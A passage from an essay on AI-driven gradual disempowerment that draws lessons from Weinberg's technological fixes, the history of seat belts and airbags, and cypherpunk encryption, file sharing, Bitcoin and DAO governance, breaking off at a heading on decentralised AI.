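Weinberg's employer stood to gain from some of his proposals too. In 1967 he suggested turning national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which he directed, into institutes that would combine technological fixes with social research. The next year he urged the presidential candidates to fund large nuclear complexes that would supply water, fertiliser and power to poor regions. But Johnston writes that he lost his post in 1973 because he had publicly criticised the safety of reactors.

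Social scientists also had professional interests. The sociologist Bernard Barber called Weinberg a "gifted amateur" and argued that research on science policy should keep close to the basic social sciences. He may have been right, but following his advice would also have given sociologists more influence. Another critic, Richard Meier, does not fit the divide between engineers and social scientists. He had worked as a research chemist and had looked for technological answers to urban poverty before Weinberg did, but he predicted that the nuclear complexes would fail unless planners also dealt with laws, customs, education and management.

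AI companies have incentives that resemble Weinberg's. Kulveit wrote in his February 2025 essay that AI laboratories gain little from engaging with gradual disempowerment. A laboratory can advertise a safer model, but it has no obvious way to profit from a finding that its success will leave customers with less influence. This would help explain why none of the 12 company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared lists this loss of influence. Bristow and colleagues also report ethics researchers' complaints that some companies punished people for raising concerns about algorithmic harms and that many of those companies now invest heavily in alignment.

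These incentives affect what researchers can study at work but do not fully determine what they believe. Kulveit and Duvenaud, for example, are technical researchers who argue that aligning individual AI systems will not be enough.

### When each side looks to the other

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them, Fortune (2026) reported. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee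 Open Letter*, a blog post that endorses the request, stresses that the signers wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one.

These people asked for government action as well as a technical answer, which suggests that their training had not taught them to see every problem as technical. They probably turned to government because they had reached the limit of what one company could do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. A team can add a safety feature to its own model but cannot make its rivals wait. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki gave a further reason in September, writing that no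 laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer.

The letter is weaker evidence about rewards. When a company's chief executive signs a letter, its employees take little risk by signing too. The signers also chose themselves, so we can't infer from their number what most AI engineers think. They were worried about AI that speeds up its own development, and someone who wants a government to control that may have no interest in taxing AI profits or strengthening unions.

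Five weeks later, the lead legislators behind three state laws on advanced AI made the opposite request. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree on a common pace among themselves. They thought coordination of this kind was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They had already legislated, but a single state cannot easily impose a common pace on developers across the world.

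Laboratory staff turned to government because one company could not bind the others. State legislators had a similar problem and turned to companies, since one state could not bind every company. Both requests support the idea that people choose remedies according to what they can do themselves, provided that this includes asking others to act when they cannot do enough alone. The idea also fits the puzzle that Bristow and colleagues noticed. Safety researchers are doubtful about developers because they know how little one developer can do under competition.

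Lawyers often favour changes in design. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software governs what people can do online, alongside law, markets and social norms, and that governments can regulate people by regulating software. Woodrow Hartzog, also a law professor, argued in *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018) that privacy law should cover the design of products as well as the use of data, because people cannot realistically manage every privacy choice that companies give them. The European Union's data protection law already requires organisations to build privacy into their systems and make it the default.

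Lessig and Hartzog do not see design as a distraction from politics, which counts against the idea that a legal education makes people ignore technology. But they want legislators to set the design requirements, so they still rely on law, the tool lawyers know.

Ralph Nader, a lawyer, had reached a similar position on cars by the mid-1960s. Weinberg wrote him what Johnston calls a "fan letter" after hearing him say on television that he was interested in remedies rather than causes. Nader replied that technical fixes were nothing new, citing automatic couplers on railway carriages, stair railings and machine guards.

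## Road safety: engineered protection, driver education and law

Nader wanted to reduce deaths on American roads through a law that forced carmakers to change their cars. Carmakers said that better highways and driver education would do more. Researchers can compare these remedies unusually well because police record nearly every road death. Weinberg had praised the safer car as a fix that avoids having to reform drivers. Drivers did prove hard to reform by persuasion, but putting safer cars on the road took legislation as well as engineering.

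### Haddon's approach to injury

William Haddon, a physician, ran the federal road safety agency that grew out of a 1966 law and later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He then led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. He approached injury much as an epidemiologist approaches disease, except that the harmful agent was energy reaching the body faster than the body could absorb it. *Injuries are not accidents*, a review of the field, traces this idea to Hugh De Haven, who in 1942 studied how people survived long falls.

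If energy does the damage, preventing the crash is only one way to prevent the injury. Haddon drew up a grid with rows for before, during and after the event, and columns for the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. *A life course approach to injury prevention* fills in the grid for a car crash. Before the crash, the driver's skill, the brakes and the speed limit matter. During it, belts and airbags matter, and so does whether people wear the belts. Driver education belongs in only one of the nine boxes, the one for the person before the crash.

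Haddon also distinguished passive protection, such as an airbag, from active protection, which requires the person to do something, often on every trip. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane reports that in head-on crashes between vehicles, an energy-absorbing steering column, which is passive, reduces drivers' deaths by 12.1 percent, and a three-point belt reduces the remaining deaths by 42 percent. But if only 14 percent of drivers wear the belt, it prevents about 6 percent of those remaining deaths, about half as many as the column.

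### Trying to persuade drivers

In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) tested whether television messages could persuade drivers to wear seat belts. They used a cable system that marketing researchers had built with two separate cables, so that neighbouring households could receive different advertisements. For nine months they showed seat belt messages on only one cable. Roadside observers recorded whether drivers were wearing belts, and the researchers used number plates to find out which cable each driver's household received. They found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups.

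Haddon, who already favoured passive protection, co-wrote the study. But the design left little room for bias, since roadside observers could not know which cable a driver had at home. Waller, Li and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of the effect of perception of risk messages*, tried brief messages about the risk of injury, with telephone follow-up, and could not show that the messages increased belt use either.

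Persuasion has done better in at least one later trial. *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt, some of whom received automated text messages for six weeks. Afterwards, 41 percent of those who received the messages said they always wore a belt, compared with 20 percent of the control group. However, participants reported their own behaviour, and they may have exaggerated after six weeks of messages about belts. The trial also measured only short-term effects.

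The small risk on each trip helps to explain why it is difficult to persuade drivers to wear seat belts. In 2025 the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). At that rate, a ten-mile drive has about a one in nine million chance of ending in a death. A driver can go without a belt for years and never see a reason to start wearing one.

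### What belt laws changed

Requiring carmakers to install seat belts did not get most people to wear them. In 1966 about 30 percent of American vehicles had belts, and 44 percent of the people who had chosen them said they always wore them, or about 13 percent of all drivers, according to Waters, Macnabb and Brown in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. Federal standards put belts in every new car from 1968, yet in 1978 only 14 percent of people in metropolitan areas wore them. The two surveys used different methods, but wearing a belt had clearly not become a habit after ten years of compulsory installation.

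The design was partly to blame. European cars already had self-adjusting belts, but American carmakers met the legal requirement with separate lap and shoulder belts that had two buckles and could stop drivers from reaching the dashboard. Few people wanted to use them. Executives complained in public that the belts were ugly, and one compared them to spaghetti. They put the cost at 23 to 34 dollars, but senators who investigated found it was about 3 dollars.

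Laws that required people to wear seat belts had a much larger effect. British Columbia's law came into force in October 1977, and by the following March belt use around Vancouver and Victoria had risen from 28 to 73 percent. It then fell to about 55 percent by the end of 1980, and approached 90 percent only after the province combined police checks with publicity and local campaigns. After New York's law took effect in 1985, more than 70 percent of people wore belts at first, but only 40 percent did three months later. Waters and her colleagues think British Columbians accepted the law more readily because public insurance made everybody pay for injuries. The province's public car insurer ran the campaigns and helped fund their research, so they had some reason to credit its work.

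The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as they adopted seat belt laws at different times. Laws that let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that required another reason for the stop raised it by about 11. By the first national survey in 1994, belt use had reached 58 percent, according to Polson, Werth and Enriquez's *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts it at 91.3 percent, with a gap of only about three points between states with the stronger kind of law and the rest. Much of the belt use that the laws started may now be habit.

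In 2024 about 9 percent of adults in front seats wore no belt, but they made up about 40 percent of front-seat deaths in daytime crashes. These figures imply that unbelted people were about seven times as likely to die as belted people. A belt reduces the risk of death in a car by about 45 percent, so going without one should, by itself, less than double the risk. Unbelted people must therefore also have more crashes or worse ones, so a safeguard that people must choose to use misses many of those who need it most.

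### How many lives the technology saved

Kahane, formerly of NHTSA, estimated how many people would have died between 1960 and 2012 if cars had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a belt. He calculated backwards from actual deaths. For example, suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with airbags and modern steering columns. Crash studies show that airbags reduce such deaths by 25.3 percent, so 510 drivers would have died without them. If the drivers had also not worn belts, 879 would have died, and with rigid steering columns as well, 1,000. In this example, the three devices together saved 619 people.

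He applied the same method to every type of crash and arrived at 613,501 lives saved.

| Equipment | Who has to act | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Each occupant, on every trip | 329,715 |
| Steering columns, door locks, padding and other built-in technology | Nobody | 231,039 |
| Frontal airbags | Nobody | 42,856 |
| Child seats | A parent, on every trip | 9,891 |

Seat belts, an active safeguard, account for more than half of the total. This complicates Haddon's preference for passive protection, because belts are more effective than any passive device when people wear them. The largest rise in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, came when states passed belt laws. The number of lives credited to each device depends partly on the order in which Kahane removed them, but the total does not.

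He also admits that the estimate is hypothetical. If deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licences, which would have saved some of the same people.

NHTSA has since extended the count, and its press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) assign credit more carefully in the agency's own *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, separating what carmakers did because of a standard from what they did voluntarily. Vehicle safety technology cost about $1 trillion over those years and brought benefits worth $17.3 trillion, 63 percent of which they attribute to the standards.

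The remaining 37 percent shows that carmakers sometimes improved safety without an order. But carmakers may act early when they expect a rule, and buyers had new reasons to ask for safety once public bodies began testing cars. IIHS credits both consumer crash ratings and federal standards for the improvement.

### Whether safer cars invite riskier driving

Kahane's method starts from the crashes that happened, so it cannot detect crashes that happened because drivers felt safer. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that such crashes cancelled out almost all the benefit. Drivers value speed and convenience as well as safety, and protection from injury gives them less reason to drive slowly. If a device reduces a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent and drivers then have 25 percent more crashes, just as many drivers die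 as before. Pedestrians, who gain nothing from the device, are worse off.

Peltzman studied how road deaths between 1947 and 1965 depended on income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and other factors. He used this to estimate how many deaths there would have been after 1965 without regulation. Engineering studies suggested that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required devices, but actual deaths were close to his prediction. He concluded that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more deaths among people outside them.

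The weak point in Peltzman's study was its prediction, which assumed that the old relationships would hold in years when much else changed. Leon Robertson, who had led the television study, replied in 1977 that the result depended on how Peltzman had built his model, and that a boom in motorcycling explained part of the rise in deaths outside cars.

Other researchers looked for the riskier driving itself. In 1984 Adrian Lund and Paul Zador of IIHS compared drivers in Newfoundland before and after its belt law with drivers in Nova Scotia, which then had no such law. The newly belted drivers did not generally drive faster or follow other cars more closely. A 1988 go-kart experiment found some compensation, since people who put on a belt after driving without one sped up more than those who took theirs off. Cohen and Einav examined traffic deaths and found no significant evidence that belt use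 had harmed people outside the car. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA claimed, as one would expect if the most dangerous drivers were the last to buckle up.

Child-resistant medicine packaging has led to the same dispute. Congress authorised rules on it in 1970, and they were applied to aspirin bottles in 1972. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi found no drop in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps, and suggested that they had lulled parents into leaving medicine within reach. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the federal agency responsible for the rules, studied prescription medicines over a longer period. In 1996 he estimated that the packaging had reduced the death rate from these medicines among children under five by up to 45 percent, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The caps protect children passively, but parents have to close them, so carelessness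 could undo part of the benefit.

Peltzman was probably right that some people respond to protection by taking more risks, but the later evidence is against his claim that this extra risk-taking cancels out nearly all of the gain in safety.

### How the airbag reached every car

American institutions took 31 years to put airbags in front of both front seats of every new car, even though airbags should have been the easy case for engineers because they work without any action by the people they protect.

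| Year | Decision | Years since the safety act |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Congress lets the federal government set safety standards for cars | 0 |
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes automatic protection for front seats | 3 |
| 1972 | It orders such protection from 1975 and allows belts with an ignition interlock until then | 6 |
| 1974 | Congress forbids the government to require the interlock | 8 |
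| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman replaces the order with a trial | 10 |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams orders automatic protection in all new cars by the 1984 model year | 11 |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels the order | 15 |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the cancellation | 17 |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores the order, with an escape clause | 18 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags for the driver and front passenger | 25 |
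| 1997 | The requirement applies to all new passenger cars | 31 |

The seat-belt interlock stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Carmakers fitted it to cars of the 1974 model year, and according to Robertson's roadside counts, about twice as many drivers wore belts in those cars as in the previous year's models. But it annoyed people, partly because a heavy bag on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Within about a year Congress had banned the requirement, along with any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

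Carmakers fought the airbag for longer, saying it cost too much and might injure children. Few people took the warning about injuries seriously, because carmakers had exaggerated the dangers of belts a few years earlier, but it proved correct. Until 1998, regulators required airbags to protect an unbelted man of average size in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour. Designing for him put people unlike him at risk, because the force needed could kill a child or a small woman. Manufacturers then made airbags less forceful. NHTSA later counted nearly 300 people killed by airbags, mostly in older models.

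In 1981 the government argued that most carmakers would use automatic belts instead of airbags, and that people would detach the belts. The insurer State Farm and others sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. The court said that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, and that about 60 official notices had imposed, changed, cancelled and restored the rule.

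Dole's rule of July 1984 required carmakers to phase in automatic protection by September 1989, unless states with two thirds of the population passed suitable seat belt laws first. Carmakers, which had long insisted on leaving drivers free to choose, now strongly supported laws that made drivers buckle up. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the country got both belt laws and automatic protection. By 1990 Chrysler's chairman Lee Iacocca, once a critic of airbags, was advertising them.

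Writing the airbag rule took little of the 31-year delay, so the delay supports the argument that institutions are slow less than it seems to. The department had a rule by 1972, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. Most of the delay came from carmakers that did not want to install airbags and from administrations that agreed with them. Engineers could have put airbags in every car at any point in those years if their employers had allowed it. This history suggests that a remedy will not necessarily arrive sooner because designers can build it sooner.

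The government's forecast was also too high. In 1977 officials expected automatic protection to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. NHTSA estimated in *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017 and seat belts saved 14,955. Officials in 1977 could not know that most Americans would come to wear belts, which leaves fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

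### Individuals and systems

Thomas Frieden, then director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, generalised from cases like these in *A Framework for Public Health Action* (2010). He arranged measures in a pyramid with counselling and education at the top, where they demand the most effort from individuals and usually do the least for the population. Medical treatment comes next, followed by long-lasting protection such as vaccines, and then by changes that make the healthy choice the default, such as safer roads and vehicles. Income and other social conditions form the base. Frieden thought a society needs measures at every level, and warned that those near the base meet the most political resistance, as the airbag did.

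The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had both worked on policies that try to improve individual choices. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), they concluded that such policies mostly have small effects, and argued that companies promote them to avoid rules that would change the system. The carmakers of the 1960s fit this description, since they recommended driver education while opposing federal standards. President Reagan also recommended better driver training when his administration cancelled the 1977 order.

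Morozov feared that technical fixes delay reform. In road safety, the promise of driver education delayed reform instead. Courses that teach people to use AI responsibly could do the same if an AI company offered them in place of changing its product.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI setting that users have to switch on is like the optional seat belt, which only 9 percent of American cars had in 1963. An assistant that withholds its answer until the user has written her own resembles the seat-belt interlock. A parliament that required such a pause might face the same anger as Congress did in 1974.

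The closest match to an airbag would be a model that does not flatter or manipulate its users, because it would protect people who never think about the danger. Other parts of agency-preserving AI cannot be passive in Haddon's sense, because people keep their skills and judgement only by using them, though designers can make that practice easier.

Researchers could also test claims about cars because a death is easy to define. Axios reports an estimated 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025. Lives saved are harder to count, as the journalist Christopher Jensen points out, but estimates can start from a reliable count of deaths. Nobody has such a count of people who have lost influence over their employer or their government.

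Insurers had to pay when people were hurt in crashes, which gave a wealthy industry a reason to sue in support of airbags, but no company loses money as directly when citizens lose influence to AI.

Finally, cars did not weaken the government that regulated them. Carmakers lobbied and for a time they won, but the spread of driving did not make courts less independent or politicians less dependent on voters and taxpayers. People died because of the delay in requiring airbags, but the government could require them as easily in 1991 as in 1972. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about AI, a government that waited 25 years to pass a comparable AI law might no longer have a reason to pass it.

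## Encryption, peer-to-peer networks and web3 as attempts to spread power

From the late 1980s, some programmers argued that software could spread power without a political victory like the act of Congress that was needed to put airbags in every American car. They planned to weaken the control that governments and large companies had over everybody else by writing programs that nobody could stop and giving them away. They and their successors tried this with encryption, file sharing and blockchains, and there is now enough data to judge who gained power from each.

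### Code instead of politics

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Timothy May, a former Intel employee, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which began as a flyer in 1988, that encryption would let people trade and make contracts without learning one another's names. He thought governments would then struggle to regulate business or collect tax. May admitted that criminals would use the technology too and that many of the state's objections would be valid, but he expected it to become "essentially unstoppable". In November 1993 he wrote that some in his circle thought it would make the state's power decline, perhaps even collapse.

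"Cypherpunks write code", wrote Eric Hughes (1993), who founded the group with Timothy May and John Gilmore, in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. They would publish it free for the whole world, because nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. He added that national laws against encryption would stop at the border. But he also wrote that privacy would become widespread only as part of a social contract, with people adopting these systems together for the common good.

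In February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where children could see it. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, John Perry Barlow (1996), co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no sovereignty there. He also thought copyright was finished, since people could copy anything endlessly at no cost. The indecency rules fell the next year because the Supreme Court struck them down, in a case brought by civil liberties groups including the Foundation.

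*Bitcoin* (2008), by an unidentified author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed a way for two people to pay each other online without a bank or any other trusted third party. Others extended the idea to web3, a planned version of the internet in which users would own and govern online services through blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly. *Why decentralization matters* (2018), an essay by the investor Chris Dixon, presents web3 as an alternative to regulating the large internet companies. Dixon argues that programmers can rebuild the internet's services, whereas telephone networks are hardware and almost impossible to rebuild. Users could vote, and could leave by selling their coins or starting a rival copy of the network. Dixon's firm invests in such networks, so he had a financial interest in the argument.

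### Encryption won, with help

The American government resisted the spread of encryption for most of the 1990s. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. After Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The researcher Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the government's access in 1994, and very few people bought phones with the chip.

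Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over the export rules, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed that source code was protected speech. Software companies also lobbied against the rules, because foreign customers wanted stronger products than the companies were allowed to sell them. The government relaxed most of its controls in January 2000, before the full appeals court could rehear Bernstein's case. The cypherpunks had needed a political victory, and they won it with the help of judges and exporters.

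Encryption has spread widely since then. Google reported in 2025 that Chrome users loaded 30 to 45 percent of pages over encrypted connections in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. By then, the non-profit Let's Encrypt had begun giving websites the necessary certificates for free, and Chrome had started to label unencrypted pages "not secure". In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages. WhatsApp had about a billion users at the time and now has more than three billion.

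Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, points out in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) that WhatsApp, which adopted Signal's encryption method, went from no encryption to full encryption in a year, while email was still unencrypted after more than thirty. (Providers now usually encrypt email on its way between them, but they can still read it.) No single company controls email, so nobody can upgrade it for everyone at once. Encryption therefore reached most people through central control, and most of them never chose it.

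Encryption also left much existing power in place. An encrypted connection to a shop's website keeps out eavesdroppers but not the shop, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can still see who writes to whom and when. When the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain in February 2025. Tax revenue in the rich countries of the OECD averaged about a third of national output in 2023, slightly more than when May distributed his manifesto.

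### From Napster to Spotify

Peer-to-peer networks let users fetch files from one another's computers instead of from a company's server. Napster, which opened in 1999, still kept a central index of users' songs, and record companies had forced it offline by July 2001. Programmers then built networks without an index. The measurement company CacheLogic estimated in 2004 that one of them, BitTorrent, carried about a third of all internet traffic. In 2005 the Supreme Court made companies liable if they encouraged users to infringe copyright. But no court could switch off BitTorrent itself, which people still use, so Hughes was right that a dispersed system is very hard to shut down.

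Twenty years after the declaration, Barlow still stood by it, and the copyright wars were perhaps his best example, according to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*. File sharing hurt the record companies, whose worldwide revenue fell by about 40 percent between 1999 and 2014. But most listeners then moved to services such as Spotify, which offered nearly every song for a monthly fee. The record industry's trade body reported revenue of 29.6 billion dollars in 2024, 69 percent of it from streaming. The five large record companies of 1999 had merged into three, which license much of the music that subscribers hear. Video viewers also moved to large services, and by late 2015 Netflix and YouTube supplied more than half of the evening download traffic on North America's fixed networks.

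Although lawsuits made peer-to-peer networks riskier and less pleasant to use, no law forced people to leave them for Spotify. People wanted cheap, convenient music, and once a company offered it, few cared who owned the system.

### Who runs Bitcoin

Bitcoin has no bank to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Instead, computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger, about once every ten minutes. The first to solve a puzzle by trial and error wins, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's computing power. Nakamoto called this "one-CPU-one-vote" and assumed that honest miners would control most of the computing power.

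Bitcoin's security depends on how widely computing power is spread among miners. An attacker with more than half the power always catches up with the honest miners eventually. If honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and an attacker finds it with a smaller probability *q*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z*. With a tenth of the power and three blocks to make up, that is (1/9)³, or 1 in 729. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks that the attacker finds in secret while a seller waits for confirmation. To keep the risk of losing a payment below 0.1 percent, the seller must wait for 5 blocks (less than an hour) if the attacker has 10 percent of the power, and 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45 percent.

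In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2022) traced mining rewards from the 20 largest mining pools to the miners who received them. About 50 miners, 0.1 percent of the total, controlled close to half of the mining capacity, and the top 10 percent controlled 90 percent. Concentration rose when the price of bitcoin fell, so the network was most exposed to an attack at those times.

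Economies of scale explain much of this concentration. Large miners can buy specialised machines in bulk and put them where electricity is cheap. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total computing power would win a block about once every two years, so small miners join pools that share rewards among their members. The developer known as 0xB10C calculated in April 2025 that six pools produced more than 95 percent of blocks. A pool does not own its members' machines, and members can leave if it cheats, but Makarov and Schoar point out that its power over them depends on how easily they can switch pools.

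Ownership of bitcoins is also concentrated. At the end of 2020 individual investors held 8.5 million, of which the top 1,000 held about 3 million and the top 10,000 about 5 million. Makarov and Schoar found this far more unequal than the distribution of wealth in the United States. Exchanges and other intermediaries held another 5.5 million on behalf of customers. Although Bitcoin was designed to work without trusted third parties, about three quarters of its real volume since 2015 had passed through exchanges or similar businesses. By October 2025 the asset manager BlackRock, through a fund for investors, and the company Strategy together held about 1.4 million bitcoins, roughly 7 percent of those in circulation.

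Still, nobody has taken over Bitcoin's ledger. Makarov and Schoar estimated that 60 to 80 percent of mining took place in China between 2015 and April 2020. When the Chinese government banned mining in 2021, the network's computing power fell by about half, then recovered within months as miners moved abroad. Bitcoin has proved very hard for a single state to stop, which was part of its purpose, though the people who gained most from its survival already had a lot of it.

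### Votes that people can buy

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, manages software on a blockchain, such as a lending service. Its members hold tokens that usually carry one vote each, and they exercise the "voice" that Dixon promised by voting on changes to the software and on how to spend the organisation's money.

Suppose a lending service has issued a million tokens. The founders and an investment fund propose a higher fee, which would cost each of 10,000 ordinary users $8 a year. Registering and voting costs $10, so only 500 of them vote.

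| Holder | Tokens | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's treasury | 300,000 | None allowed |
| Founders | 150,000 | 150,000 for |
| Investment fund | 130,000 | 130,000 for |
| Exchange, on behalf of customers | 120,000 | None |
| 10,000 users with 30 tokens each | 300,000 | 15,000 against |

Two founders who hold 28 percent of the tokens have cast 95 percent of the votes. If the founders won, the 10,000 users would together lose 80,000 dollars a year, but each user saves 2 dollars in the first year by not voting. To defeat the founders, at least 9,334 users would need to vote. If 3,000 users had given their votes to a delegate who sided with the founders, the other 7,000 would have lost by 370,000 votes to 210,000 even if they had all voted.

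Voting power in real DAOs is often concentrated. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs, using data up to September 2025. In 32 of the 36 that require voters to register, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At Uniswap, a trading service, 63 percent of the tokens were eligible but holders had registered only 19 percent. Fifteen DAOs also make voters lock up their tokens for a time, which is easier for a fund than for somebody who may need the money. Earlier research cited in the paper found that in most DAOs, three wallets cast more than half of the votes.

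*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) lists five other studies, published between 2022 and 2024, that also found voting power highly concentrated. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of the field, voters who each held more than 5 percent of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power. The review adds that exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase hold many customers' tokens and could technically vote with them, though they never have.

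Delegation was supposed to help people who had no time to vote, but it also concentrates votes among a few delegates. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) report that Tally, a popular website for choosing delegates, lists the most powerful first by default, which brings them still more votes. They also found that many delegates did not share the priorities of the people whose votes they held. However, in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), delegates who held 1 percent more votes of their own had about 1.6 percent fewer from others, so delegation can also give power to people with few tokens.

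One vote per person would be fairer, but a blockchain cannot show whether two wallets belong to the same person. Anybody can open a thousand wallets for free, so one person could vote a thousand times. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address for the same reason and tied votes to computing power, which is costly to fake. This protects the system from cheats but gives more votes to people with more money. A state can count each citizen once because it keeps a register. To give its members equal votes, a DAO would have to create a register or trust somebody who has one.

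### Decisions and servers

Even equal votes would leave somebody in charge of matters that the software does not cover. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, 2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, argues that code, like a contract, cannot provide for every eventuality. Firms need managers to handle what their contracts leave out, and decentralised financial services likewise need some way to make decisions. This usually revolves around token holders, often including the developers.

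A system that nobody can intervene in can be worse than one controlled by a few people. In October 2021 an update to the lending service Compound began handing out $90 million in rewards by mistake, and Compound's founder said nobody had the controls to stop the payments.

Aramonte and colleagues also give two reasons why power concentrates in blockchains whose validators, the equivalent of miners, put up coins as a stake. Running a validator has mostly fixed costs, which favours large holders, and many projects give insiders a substantial share of the coins at the start. This concentration is convenient for regulators because the projects have recreated the kind of body that a state can regulate, and Aramonte and colleagues call the people who govern these services the "natural entry points" for public policy.

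Marlinspike's explanation starts with ordinary users, who don't want to run their own servers. A phone cannot hold a blockchain, so an app has to get the blockchain's contents from somebody else's computer. He built two web3 apps to see how they worked and found that almost all such apps relied on one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy, and accepted their data without checking it. He also made a non-fungible token, a tradable record of ownership that points to a picture, and programmed the picture to change depending on who viewed it. After a few days the marketplace OpenSea removed the token. It then vanished from his digital wallet, which got its information from OpenSea, even though the blockchain still recorded him as the owner.

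Many web3 users still depend on Infura. When a failure at Amazon's cloud service disrupted it in October 2025, some users of the popular wallet MetaMask saw balances of zero although the blockchain was working normally. The programmer André Staltz, in his reply *Some people want to run their own servers*, rejects Marlinspike's claim that people don't want to do so, but he accepts that web3 is centralising and that many of its supporters do not seem to care. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, also rejects the claim, according to *Answering Moxie's web3 piece*. Enthusiasts do run their own servers, but this doesn't make the millions who rely on Infura any more independent.

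### Where one person's choice is enough

Defenders of the cypherpunks can answer that code did spread power where individuals could use it by themselves. Somebody who encrypts a laptop is immediately safer from thieves, even if nobody else does the same, and two friends can use Signal without a vote, treasury or elected delegate. Bitcoin and DAOs, however, need shared rules that somebody has to maintain and change, so whoever has the most money or patience can win control of them.

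Encryption gives users an advantage over attackers, because adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. Even a government cannot try every possible key for a well-made cipher that uses 128-bit keys. Mining and token votes have no such asymmetry, because someone who spends ten times as much gets about ten times the power or more.

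People can encrypt their laptops on their own, but private messaging depends on others. Hughes wrote that "we can't get privacy unless we all do". A messaging app is useless without other people on it, and the only person using anonymous email would be easy to identify. WhatsApp's users also depend on a company that could change the app and on governments that allow it to encrypt. Encryption needed collective decisions too, such as relaxing the export rules, but most of these only had to be made once.

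### Decentralised and defensive AI

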